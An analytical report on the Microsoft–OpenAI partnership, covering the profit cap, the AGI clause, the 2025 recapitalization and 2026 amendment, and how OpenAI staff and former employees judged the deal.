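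Piedmont Exedra lists three ways Microsoft earned money from the partnership: OpenAI's payments for Azure, a share of profits, and a return on its equity. The Decoder reported that Microsoft claimed about 49 percent of OpenAI's profits before the recapitalization. Wetter put Microsoft's direct revenue from the partnership at $9.5 billion through March 2025. The Information, a technology news site, arrived at more than $30 billion for 2023 to 2025 by also counting sales of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Both figures are revenue, not profit, and Microsoft had spent far more than either on data centers and hosting. Still, they support Hood's 2019 prediction that Microsoft's main returns would come from outside the profit cap.

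### The profit cap in dollars

The cap on returns of 100 times an investor's stake applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated each later cap separately and expected the multiples to fall. The University of Michigan invested $20 million in the first round, and The Next Web reports that this stake had a "target redemption value" of $2 billion, or 100 times the investment. Microsoft invested after that round, and OpenAI declined to tell Kahn what Microsoft's cap was.

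Microsoft's ceiling was much lower than the $1.3 trillion that the same multiple of 100 would have allowed on its $13 billion investment. In a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, Brad Smith, the company's president, put the maximum return at $92 billion. That is about seven times the investment, which fits a 2021 remark by Altman, quoted in the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, that the cap was in "single digits now". Microsoft's first $1 billion cannot have had a cap of 100 times, because that investment alone could then have returned $100 billion. The multiples for each of the three investments are not public.

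News accounts call the $92 billion a projection or, in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), a target. The figure was probably the cap. According to a footnote in the memo, it would grow by 20 percent a year from 2025, and a sales forecast would not normally grow at a fixed rate with no end date.

The annual increase made it less likely that Microsoft's profits would ever pass the cap and leave something for the nonprofit. After four increases the cap would have been about $190 billion, and after ten about $570 billion. The longer OpenAI took to become profitable, the more it would have owed Microsoft before the nonprofit received anything, so delaying products for safety reasons could have cost the nonprofit money.

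In July 2019 Hood had called the cap neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She was right for a lab with no products. But in October 2025 investors valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion, more than the roughly $110 billion the old cap would have reached after one 20 percent increase. The comparison is rough, because a share price reflects profits that may come decades later, while the cap limited actual payouts. Still, it suggests that the cap was beginning to matter at about the time OpenAI abolished it.

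### The AGI clause

Microsoft faced a cap on the money it could take and, under the AGI clause, a limit on the technology it could have. In 2019 OpenAI offered Microsoft licenses only to its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces that phrase through the companies' later statements. By 2023 OpenAI was more explicit. According to VentureBeat, the six members of the nonprofit's board would determine when the company had "attained AGI", and Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms would not cover an AGI system.

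If OpenAI's board had declared AGI, Microsoft would have had no right to the most valuable system, despite having paid for years of research and built Copilot and other products on the results. If the board never declared AGI, Microsoft would keep its access through 2030, The Information reported.

OpenAI wanted the clause so that nobody would own AGI for profit. With AGI outside the license, the nonprofit could decide whether to release it, who might use it and on what terms. No company would have a contractual right to sell it, not even Microsoft, which was funding the research. On paper, this was the agreement's strongest protection for the mission. But Microsoft had few reservations about it in 2019, according to The Information, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

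What Microsoft got depended on what counted as AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague to settle a dispute over tens of billions of dollars. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete definition in 2023. According to Willison's summary, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

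That number is close to the sum of the caps. Microsoft's cap was $92 billion and Michigan's was $2 billion. Pignolet attributes $50 million to Khosla and Aphorism, and a hundred times that is another $5 billion, for a total of $99 billion. The companies seem to have defined AGI as technology good enough to pay off the early investors in full.

A company about to invest $10 billion had good reason to want a test like this, since it made an arbitrary declaration harder. But the test doesn't measure safety. An AI system could be dangerous to release, or able to do most people's jobs, years before anyone could show that it would earn $100 billion. Until then, Microsoft would keep its rights to the system, and the nonprofit's board could not use the clause to withhold it, even if the board thought it was dangerous.

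Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, describes OpenAI as having much more discretion. She writes that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly feared it would declare AGI prematurely to escape the contract. Both accounts could be right, because the test depended on how much a system *could* earn, and OpenAI's board would have made that forecast.

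The clause also gave both companies commercial motives that could distort their judgment of whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI could gain its independence by declaring AGI, and Microsoft could lose its license. By the end of 2024 OpenAI was considering whether to drop the clause to attract more investment from Microsoft, according to Data Center Dynamics, which cited the Financial Times. Altman told a conference that OpenAI had not known at the start that it would become a product company or need so much capital. "If we knew those things, we would have picked a different structure," he said.

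### The recapitalization of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would replace the capped-profit company with one that could sell ordinary shares. A financing round led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank depended on OpenAI finishing this change by the end of 2025. Wetter testified that the change was a Major Decision under the 2019 agreement, so OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to get SoftBank's money. The negotiations took most of a year.

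The two sides had to convert Microsoft's capped claim into a percentage of the new company, and they disagreed about what the company was worth. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion. Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. The gap reflects the clients' opposing interests. If the cap were a simple debt of $92 billion, it would equal 52 percent of a company worth $177 billion, but only 26 percent of one worth $353 billion. The real calculation was surely more complicated, because Microsoft's claim was on future profits that might never come, but a low valuation still favored Microsoft.

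Microsoft and OpenAI settled on a 32.5 percent stake for Microsoft. OpenAI had also sold shares to other investors, which diluted that stake to about 27 percent. At a valuation of $500 billion, it was worth about $135 billion, or ten times what Microsoft had invested. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, got 26 percent, and neither stake has a cap.

In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) set out the commercial terms. Microsoft's main gains were these:

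- OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and would include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement did not explain what those guardrails were.
- An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.
- Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration of AGI, it would have to stay below certain limits on computing power, which OpenAI described as far larger than the systems behind today's leading models.

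OpenAI won more freedom in return. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's new cloud business before any competitor. OpenAI could now develop some products with other companies, keep its future consumer devices out of Microsoft's license, and release some models for anyone to download. Six days after closing the deal, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services. The analyst Zeus Kerravala told Nolan that Microsoft had traded cloud exclusivity, "something it was struggling to meet anyway", for long-term access to the technology. His view seems right, because by 2025 OpenAI wanted more computing power than Microsoft could easily supply, and exclusivity was losing its value.

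The panel improved on the old clause in one respect, since OpenAI's board could no longer profit from declaring AGI hastily. But a declaration now mattered much less. The old clause was meant to keep AGI from Microsoft, and a declaration would no longer do that before 2033. It would still end the exclusivity of Microsoft's license, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to OpenAI's research methods, though that access would end in 2030 anyway.

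The research terms raise another safety problem. OpenAI's definition of research includes models intended only for internal use, so Microsoft might still have rights to a model that OpenAI held back because it was too dangerous to release. Nolan reads the terms more narrowly and says that Microsoft does not get the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the core design of research models. OpenAI's wording on this point is hard to follow, but the full contract would presumably settle it.

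Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Before 2025 it was last in line and was entitled to everything above the caps. Now it receives a fixed share from the first dollar. Suppose the caps for everyone ahead of it added up to $200 billion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $200 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules and would get $52 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out $2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $1.8 trillion under the old rules and would get $520 billion now. The two arrangements would pay the nonprofit the same amount if OpenAI paid out about $270 billion.

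Taylor (2025), writing for OpenAI's board in *Built to benefit everyone*, emphasizes the first case, saying that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". This is an advantage for a charity that wants to spend money soon. But the founders designed the cap for the second case, in which AGI creates more wealth than any company ever has and the public gets most of it. OpenAI included some protection for that case by giving the Foundation a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has said the additional equity would be "significant" but has not given a number, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the old promise it restores.

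The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the recapitalization go ahead after securing conditions. Microsoft needed nothing further from them.

### The amendment of April 2026

Microsoft's rights were conditional on the AGI panel for six months. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged. On April 27 they announced an amendment, and Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) listed the same terms. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to other companies too. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Azure remains its primary cloud and gets new products first, unless Microsoft can't or won't support them.

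Microsoft also no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes as what Microsoft got for giving up exclusivity. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, up to a total that The Information put at $38 billion. These payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. GeekWire also reported that the companies had removed it. The announcement doesn't mention the panel or the separate rights to research, so part of the clause may remain in the contract. Nothing in the published terms now makes Microsoft's license or its income from OpenAI depend on whether OpenAI has built AGI.

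OpenAI is much less dependent on Microsoft as a result. Microsoft can no longer stop OpenAI from selling through its competitors, and Amazon quickly moved to offer OpenAI's models on its own cloud. This weakens one of the main ways a funder can influence a lab. But the new freedom helps OpenAI's business sell more, while the nonprofit's board lost the term that had belonged to it. The $250 billion commitment to Azure also seems to stand, since neither company mentioned any change to it.

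OpenAI's *Our structure* gives current ownership as roughly 27 percent for Microsoft, 26 percent for the Foundation, and 47 percent for employees and other investors, but these figures are from October 2025 and the stakes have probably shrunk since. In March 2026 OpenAI secured $122 billion from investors at a valuation of about $852 billion including the new money, according to Daiwa Institute of Research (2026). The new shares would be about 14 percent of the company. If Microsoft bought none of them, its stake fell to about 23 percent, worth nearly $200 billion. Microsoft says only that it is "a major shareholder".

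The Major Decisions veto belonged to a partnership that no longer exists. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has said whether Microsoft kept any similar right by contract. OpenAI says only the Foundation has the special voting rights to appoint the company's directors, and that it can replace them at any time. Microsoft's shares would not be enough to block a decision that needs a simple majority. On this point, the nonprofit looks stronger than it did under the 2019 agreement, though seven of its eight directors also sat on the company's board after the recapitalization.

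The table compares the protections that OpenAI described in 2019 with the terms the companies have since published.

| Safeguard in 2019 | What is left of it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit's board controls the company. | The Foundation appoints and can replace every director of the company but owns only about a quarter of it. |
| The charter comes first, even if investors lose their whole stake. | The company must advance its mission and consider the interests of everyone with a stake in it, including shareholders. |
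| Only a minority of the board may have a financial stake, and only members without one vote on conflicts of interest. | OpenAI describes all the Foundation's directors except Altman as independent. Its account of the new structure does not mention the voting rule. |
| A cap limits each investor's return. | Nothing. Every shareholder has ordinary stock with no upper limit. |
| The nonprofit receives all profit above the caps. | The Foundation has its stake of about a quarter, plus a warrant that pays if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. |
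| OpenAI may refuse to license any technology if doing so conflicts with its mission. | Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. |
| Microsoft's license excludes AGI, and the nonprofit's board decides when OpenAI has reached it. | The license includes models built after AGI, and Microsoft's revenue share no longer depends on OpenAI's technical progress. |
| OpenAI will merge with a lab that shares its values to avoid a race, even if investors get nothing. | Microsoft could veto a merger from July 2019 until the recapitalization. The published terms since then include neither the veto nor the promise. |

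## How did OpenAI's staff judge the deal in 2019 and 2020?

Some OpenAI staff objected to Microsoft's terms before the deal closed in the summer of 2019. The best-known critic is Dario Amodei, who then led the safety team and is now chief executive of Anthropic. He complained that the terms were bad and that Altman had misled colleagues about them, but he seems to have favored taking the money. Later retellings tend to merge these two complaints with a third, that OpenAI took corporate money at all.

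Much of the evidence comes from Farrow and Marantz's investigation for The New Yorker. Tech Brew reports that they drew on more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while working at OpenAI. Notes taken at the time are better evidence than his later memories, especially since he now runs a competitor, but they record only his side of a long quarrel.

### Taking the money

Amodei had good reason to want Microsoft's billion dollars. He says in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, a late 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, that he came to believe in the "scaling hypothesis" around 2016 or 2017. This is the idea that AI models keep improving as developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power. A developer who believes this expects to need a lot of money. According to Farrow and Marantz, Amodei helped pitch the deal to Bill Gates.

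He did worry about what fundraising was doing to OpenAI. He had considered quitting over the "countries plan" in 2017, and he wrote that in 2018 "everything was a rotating set of schemes to raise money". He thought OpenAI needed a clear statement of what it would and would not do. By his own account, he began drafting the charter in early 2018 and pressed Altman and Brockman to include the merge-and-assist clause. He accepted that OpenAI would have to raise money, but wanted the charter to limit what it would do to get it.

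Other employees had better grounds for objecting to any investor at all. According to the investigation, as quoted by Zvi, Altman had told early recruits that OpenAI would remain a pure nonprofit, and programmers took large pay cuts to join. For them, creating the capped-profit company broke a promise, whatever Microsoft's terms were. The new company also offered them equity, which may have made the change easier to accept.

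### The merger veto

During the negotiations in spring 2019, many people on the safety team feared that Microsoft would insert provisions that overrode OpenAI's ethical commitments. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to preserve the merge-and-assist clause, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. He recalled, "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed."

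He probably ranked the clause first because keeping it would require OpenAI to give up more than any other promise in the charter. A successful company might publish safety research or work with other institutions anyway, since both are good for its reputation, but no ordinary company would promise to give up the race to a competitor. Tech Brew describes the clause as a promise that OpenAI would donate its resources to that competitor.

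If Google had been a year away from AGI and was being careful about safety, OpenAI could have fully kept its promise by merging with Google's lab, or by dissolving itself and handing over its staff and models. Microsoft had the right to approve or block either step, so OpenAI would have had to ask Microsoft to write off its investment for the benefit of Google, the competitor Microsoft had invested to catch. Without Microsoft's consent, OpenAI could still have stopped training models and lent Google its researchers. But the company would have had to stay in existence, presumably with Microsoft's license still in force, and Microsoft could have kept competing with the technology it already had.

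The veto over mergers could thus void the clause in the situation where it mattered most. Amodei's eighty percent figure reflected his opinion of what the charter was worth without its most demanding promise. He had a point, because the charter's other commitments, such as spreading the benefits of AGI widely and cooperating with other institutions, are so general that OpenAI could hardly be caught breaking them. But he overstated the damage, since the veto didn't affect those commitments, Microsoft might have agreed to a merger, and OpenAI could have given a rival a good deal of help without one.

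### Access to OpenAI's models

Karen Hao, a journalist who has covered OpenAI since 2019, reports another complaint in *Empire of AI* (2025). Amodei and his colleagues learned that Altman had promised Microsoft access to more of OpenAI's technology than they had understood from him. They feared this would make it hard to withhold a model that turned out to be unsafe.

OpenAI had faced that decision only months earlier, in February 2019, when it released a small version of GPT-2, a language model that Amodei had helped to build. It held back the full version because people might misuse it. A lab with no outside commitments can make such a choice alone. Once a partner has paid for access, the lab has to persuade the partner to agree or break the contract, and the partner may already have built products on earlier versions.

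OpenAI publicly maintained that it had kept this freedom, telling Fortune (2019) that it would refuse any license that went against its mission. This is a good answer for licenses OpenAI had yet to grant, but it doesn't address the safety staff's worry about technology already promised. Employees who hadn't seen the contract had to rely on Altman's description of it.

### What Altman told his colleagues

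Amodei confronted Altman about the merger provision, and Altman denied that it existed. Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman told The New Yorker that he doesn't remember this. Zvi quotes the passage but amends it to say that Altman *claims* not to remember.

The internal memo of June 2019 that became public through Musk's lawsuit also lists Microsoft's right to approve mergers, so the provision's existence is not in doubt. It is harder to establish what Altman knew. Lawyers often add terms late in a negotiation, and he might have honestly denied the provision if he had not read the final draft. That would be careless rather than dishonest, but it would concern the point Amodei had ranked above all others. The colleague who confirmed the text could probably say how Altman reacted, but the published accounts don't name that person.

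The merger provision is easier to check than most of the other incidents in the documents because part of the story is in writing. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz describing the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", and they concede that none of it is conclusive proof.

Amodei already doubted Altman's promises. A March 2026 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished in the Greek newspaper To Vima, traces his doubts to early 2018. Amodei agreed to stay at OpenAI on the condition that Brockman and Sutskever, who had been running it, would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. Brockman told The New Yorker that this was an informal offer and "purely altruistic".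 The two promises don't strictly contradict each other, but Amodei felt they did, and he would have had that experience in mind when he read the contract in June 2019.

According to *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of Hao's book, Amodei took the matter so seriously because he thought AI might devastate civilization. He therefore regarded Altman's lack of openness about the deal, and his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, as "alarming, immoral behavior that could jeopardize the fate of humanity". Someone who expected AI to be an ordinary technology might have seen the same conduct as typical of a hard-driving executive. The complaint about disclosure was also the hardest to settle, because OpenAI could renegotiate a bad term, but employees who no longer believed Altman's account of one contract had little reason to believe him about the next.

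### Karnofsky's vote

Holden Karnofsky, a member of the nonprofit's board, objected to the price at which the nonprofit was giving up its assets. His objection concerned the new capped-profit company, which OpenAI set up before Microsoft invested in it. At the time, Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had promised OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Under terms that Open Philanthropy (2017) describes, he joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its safety work. The full $30 million would be more than a fifth of all donations OpenAI had received by 2021, so he had a particular reason to ask what the donors' money had bought.

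Karnofsky argued that the plan severely undervalued the nonprofit. "I can't do that in good faith," he said, according to the investigation as quoted by Zvi. A low valuation reduces a nonprofit's share of the new company. For example, if a charity contributes software worth $300 million and an investor adds $100 million in cash, the charity should own three-quarters of the company. If the software is valued at only $100 million, the charity gets half, and the investor gains an extra quarter of the company for nothing. OpenAI's nonprofit was also entitled to all profits above the investors' caps, so anyone who expected enormous profits could think it had done well. But if OpenAI turned out to be only moderately successful, the split below the caps would decide what the public got.

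People disagree about how Karnofsky voted. According to notes from the time, he voted against the plan. Farrow and Marantz report that a lawyer for the board warned that his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further" whether the new structure was legitimate. They say the minutes then recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI replied that several employees remember him abstaining, and it provided the minutes.

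The minutes can't settle the dispute because they are allegedly wrong. The notes are better evidence of what happened in the room, but it is not public who wrote them. The board approved the structure either way, but a recorded "no" would have mattered later because a state attorney general reviewing the conversion would have seen that a director thought the charity was selling too cheaply. Zvi discusses the episode under the heading of securities fraud, which goes well beyond the evidence. The investigation refers only to a potential falsification of business records.

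Karnofsky is married to Dario Amodei's sister, Daniela, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. The three had lived in the same group house in San Francisco in 2016. His objection therefore isn't entirely independent support for Dario's view of Altman. But it probably went against his family's financial interest, because if the nonprofit received too little, investors and employees received too much, and Karnofsky has since disclosed a financial interest in OpenAI through his wife.

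### Why most of the staff accepted it

Most of OpenAI's employees did not leave over the deal, and their leaders gave them several reasons to accept it. Sutskever, the chief scientist, said that OpenAI had reached the limit of what it could raise as a pure nonprofit. When OpenAI announced the capped-profit company, it promised staff as well as investors a share of any profits up to the cap. Employees could therefore tell themselves that the deal would pay for the research, reward them for their work and still leave most of the value of AGI to the public.

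They also worked in a place where people talked about the mission constantly. In February 2020 Hao published a long feature on OpenAI in MIT Technology Review. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) summarized it and commented that the charter had taken on "a quasi-religious quality". Brockman recited passages from the charter when Hao interviewed him, and OpenAI considered employees' grasp of it when setting their pay. This emphasis may have reassured staff that Microsoft's money had changed nothing important, but it also meant that many of them knew the charter well enough to notice if the company broke it.

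Hao's conclusion was less favorable. After three days in the office and nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators and others, she found a gap between "what the company publicly espouses and how it operates behind closed doors". She thought rivalry with other labs and "mounting pressure for ever more funding" had gradually made OpenAI more secretive and less cooperative than its founders intended. The forum post *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review* quotes her as explaining that many of these people insisted on anonymity because they had no permission to speak or feared retaliation. Some of those who stayed evidently had doubts, so keeping a job at OpenAI does not show that someone supported the deal.

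Amodei shows how hard it is to sort the staff into supporters and opponents. He discovered the veto in the merger provision in June 2019 but stayed for another year and a half. Later in 2019 he asked for a promotion to vice president of research and got it. His team then built GPT-3 on a supercomputer that Microsoft paid for, and he told Lex Fridman that he had been involved in turning the model into a product. He may have stayed because he hoped to have more influence from inside, or because he wanted to finish the work.

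### The split that created Anthropic

The promotion eased the conflict only briefly. In an email to the board in November 2019, Altman wrote that Dario Amodei would report directly to him and had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". A few months later, Altman called Dario and Daniela Amodei into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. When he said another executive had told him, Daniela fetched the executive, who knew nothing about it. Altman then denied saying so, and the meeting ended in shouting, according to the Wall Street Journal. Altman told The New Yorker that he had accused them only of "political behavior".

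In March 2020 Altman asked the executives to review one another's work. Brockman accused Daniela in writing of using bureaucracy to get her way, and she rebutted him point by point. Late that year a group formed around Dario to start a new company. Altman went to his house to ask him to stay. Dario said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

Weeks before he left OpenAI with Daniela and nearly a dozen others, Dario wrote a memo that distinguished "market" companies from "public-good" companies. Market companies, such as OpenAI, expect to improve the world by selling useful products, eventually including AGI. Public-good companies do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI directly. He thought the ideal was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market, so although the memo criticized OpenAI's priorities, he was not opposed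 to commerce.

Amodei has become blunter in public about why he left OpenAI. Fortune's introduction to a 2023 interview with him reported that he quit because he wanted to build "a more trusted model". On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he answered "False" to the claim that his group had left because of the Microsoft deal, and he denied that they had left because they disliked commercialization. But he said there had been many questions about "exactly how we do the deal with Microsoft", and that he wanted safety to be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". He had concluded that arguing with a boss about someone else's vision was a waste of effort, and that if he built a better lab, competitors would copy it.

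Amodei went further in June 2026, when he told Bloomberg's Emily Chang in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that disagreements about safety were "not sufficient to leave", since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said he left because he had stopped trusting OpenAI's leaders and saw "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty". Business Today (2026) gave a much milder summary of his reasons, describing them as concerns about AI safety and governance.

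These explanations are compatible with his anger in 2019. Amodei could have accepted Microsoft's money, disliked some of the terms, and decided from the way Altman handled them that he couldn't trust Altman. If so, the deal contributed to the departure by damaging trust, as did the conflicting promises of 2018 and the accusation of plotting. It was probably not the main cause. Hagey and Jin don't mention the Microsoft deal in their detailed history of the rift, but they write at length about fights over power and credit, including Amodei's anger at being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama.

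His account is also convenient for him. By the time he denied leaving over Microsoft, Anthropic had taken billions from Amazon and Google, so he could hardly call a large corporate investment reason enough to quit a lab. As a competitor, he also gains more by calling Altman dishonest than by admitting to a quarrel over status. But the order of events supports his denial, since he stayed for eighteen months after he read the provision. The others who left with him may have given the deal more weight than he did. Hao writes that Anthropic's founders fundamentally disagreed with OpenAI's executives about how seriously to take the risk of catastrophe, and people who took it more seriously had the most reason to fear a contract that made it harder to stop.

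## How did staff judge the deal later, and how reliable is their testimony?

On a Friday in November 2023, three years after Amodei's group left, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of 770 employees (97 percent) had signed a letter saying they would quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and took him back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The letter is weak evidence that staff were comfortable with the partnership, because they had very different reasons for signing, and most of those reasons had little to do with whether Microsoft's money was good for the mission.

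### Why 747 people signed

Some staff were loyal to Altman. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned within hours of the firing, before Microsoft offered anyone a job. Others may have objected to how the board behaved. In passages quoted by Fortune (2023), the signatories wrote that the directors' conduct "has undermined our mission and our company" and complained that the board had given no evidence for its allegations. Altman's side was also lobbying. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who fired him, testified in 2026 that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

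Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was offering to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. At that price, a 0.01% stake was worth $8.6 million. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, wrote that Thrive had not yet wired the money and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. She also understood that one of OpenAI's venture investors had helped draft the letter. The Information reported that the sale was on again after Altman returned.

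The share sale gave employees a financial reason to sign the letter, but not to carry out its threat to move to Microsoft. Anyone who moved would have left behind shares that were losing value. If the board gave in, employees would keep their jobs and could sell their shares.

By Monday night it also took some courage not to sign, because only 23 people hadn't, and their colleagues could probably work out who they were. Helen Toner, another of the directors who fired Altman, later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support him.

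Sutskever signed even though he had helped to fire Altman and had written a memo to the board describing a "consistent pattern of lying". He testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported. A safety researcher could have reasoned similarly. If several hundred colleagues moved to Microsoft, they would keep building similar models at a company with no charter or nonprofit board, where safety would probably count for less. Someone who distrusted both Altman and Microsoft might still have preferred Altman at OpenAI.

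The staff had also changed since the first Microsoft deal. OpenAI had around 100 employees when it announced the capped-profit company in March 2019, so at least about 670 of the 770 had joined after it began looking for investors. People who thought corporate money would ruin the mission were less likely to apply.

The letter is therefore evidence of employees' power more than of what they thought of Microsoft's terms. In 2017 employees had stopped the "countries plan" by talking about quitting. In 2023 they used the same threat to overrule the nonprofit's board, which was supposed to put the mission ahead of everyone's financial interests, including the employees' own. Microsoft's job offer made the threat more credible, but employees had other options. Salesforce's chief executive offered to match their salaries, and an investor told the Financial Times that rivals were "crawling all over"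 OpenAI's staff.

### The brief by twelve former employees

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file an amicus brief, which gives a court the views of outsiders to a lawsuit, in Musk's case against OpenAI. They defended the nonprofit's power over the business. They had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, mostly on AI safety and policy. OpenAI then planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that would run its own operations, leaving the nonprofit as a shareholder.

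The former employees argued that OpenAI had used nonprofit control to recruit them. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, they said some people had turned down Google or Anthropic because they believed the nonprofit's oversight would keep OpenAI ethical. Firstpost reports that they also described a staff meeting around the end of 2020, at which Altman called the nonprofit's governance "critical" to putting safety and broad benefits ahead of short-term profit. Amodei's group was leaving at about that time, so Altman had a particular reason to reassure the staff who remained.

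This claim is easy to believe because OpenAI made the same promise in public. It told investors in 2019 that the charter came first, and Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that "the Nonprofit's principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". OpenAI also benefited commercially from nonprofit control, which attracted researchers who might otherwise have gone to a competitor. It could benefit in this way even if the nonprofit never restrained the business.

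Todor Markov, one of the twelve, called the charter "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent" in a sworn declaration quoted by Goldman (2025) in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. He based this mainly on a separate dispute, in which OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements never to criticize the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. Altman denied knowing about this, but documents bearing his signature later surfaced. Markov concluded that Altman had lied about the agreements and was probably lying about the charter too.

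By Amodei's account, Altman had also denied in 2019 that Microsoft's merger provision existed. Two such denials are harder to excuse than one, although a busy chief executive might sign many documents without reading them. But Markov's conclusion about the charter is a guess about Altman's motives, and the rest of the brief doesn't depend on it.

The brief's other main argument was about the merge-and-assist clause. Investors had just valued OpenAI at $300 billion, and they would lose much of that value if the company stopped competing with a rival. The former employees argued that shareholders would have an incentive to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety to do so". They concluded that under the new structure OpenAI "can no longer credibly commit" to helping a rival.

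Their account of the incentives is convincing, but nonprofit control had not solved the problem. Microsoft had been able to block a merger since 2019, and in November 2023 the board had full legal power to choose a chief executive but could not enforce its choice. If the board had tried to hand OpenAI's work to a competitor, employees with valuable shares might well have revolted again. OpenAI's final recapitalization left the nonprofit with the power to appoint and replace the company's directors, which is more power than the twelve had feared it would keep. It is less clear that the nonprofit could use this power if both staff and investors objected.

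OpenAI replied, "Our nonprofit isn't going anywhere, and our mission will remain the same." It added that it was adopting the same structure as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". Markov was one of them. The comparison is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks a safety-minded lab can never be a public benefit corporation, but it doesn't answer the complaint about recruitment, because Anthropic had not hired people by promising them control by a nonprofit.

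Markov's job at a competitor gives him a reason to criticize OpenAI, but he also had a financial reason to keep quiet. He told Goldman, "A large fraction of my life's savings are in OpenAI equity," and said he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. He said the brief had nothing to do with supporting Musk and that he wanted to keep the nonprofit in control.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to admit the brief. She wrote that it contained factual assertions and did not help her understand the legal issues in the motions before her. Judges use amicus briefs mainly for their legal arguments, and facts at trial come from witnesses whom the other side can question, so her decision doesn't mean she thought the former employees were wrong.

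Former staff other than the twelve also raised concerns. Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI before resigning, wrote of the restructuring plan, "Not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI." Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of AI policy, warned that the nonprofit was gradually losing control. Less than two weeks after the brief, Fortune reported that another group had published the Not For Private Gain letter. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Neither had worked for OpenAI or had any obvious stake in a competitor's success.

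### What Rosie Campbell told the court

Rosie Campbell, one of the twelve, did testify before a jury when Musk's lawyers called her in May 2026. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she joined OpenAI for its mission and later worked on its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. One of the team's main worries was that a few companies would control far too much of the world's AI.

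Campbell testified that while she worked at OpenAI, it became less focused on research and more focused on commercial products. After Altman's return in 2023, she worried that the new directors had less safety experience than the ones they replaced. In late 2024 she learned that OpenAI was dissolving her team. In May of that year it had closed the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under human control. OpenAI let members of both teams look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, and she left. She told the jury that without such work OpenAI would find it "difficult to achieve the mission".

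On cross-examination, the defense asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of computing power, of the kind Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial AI products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

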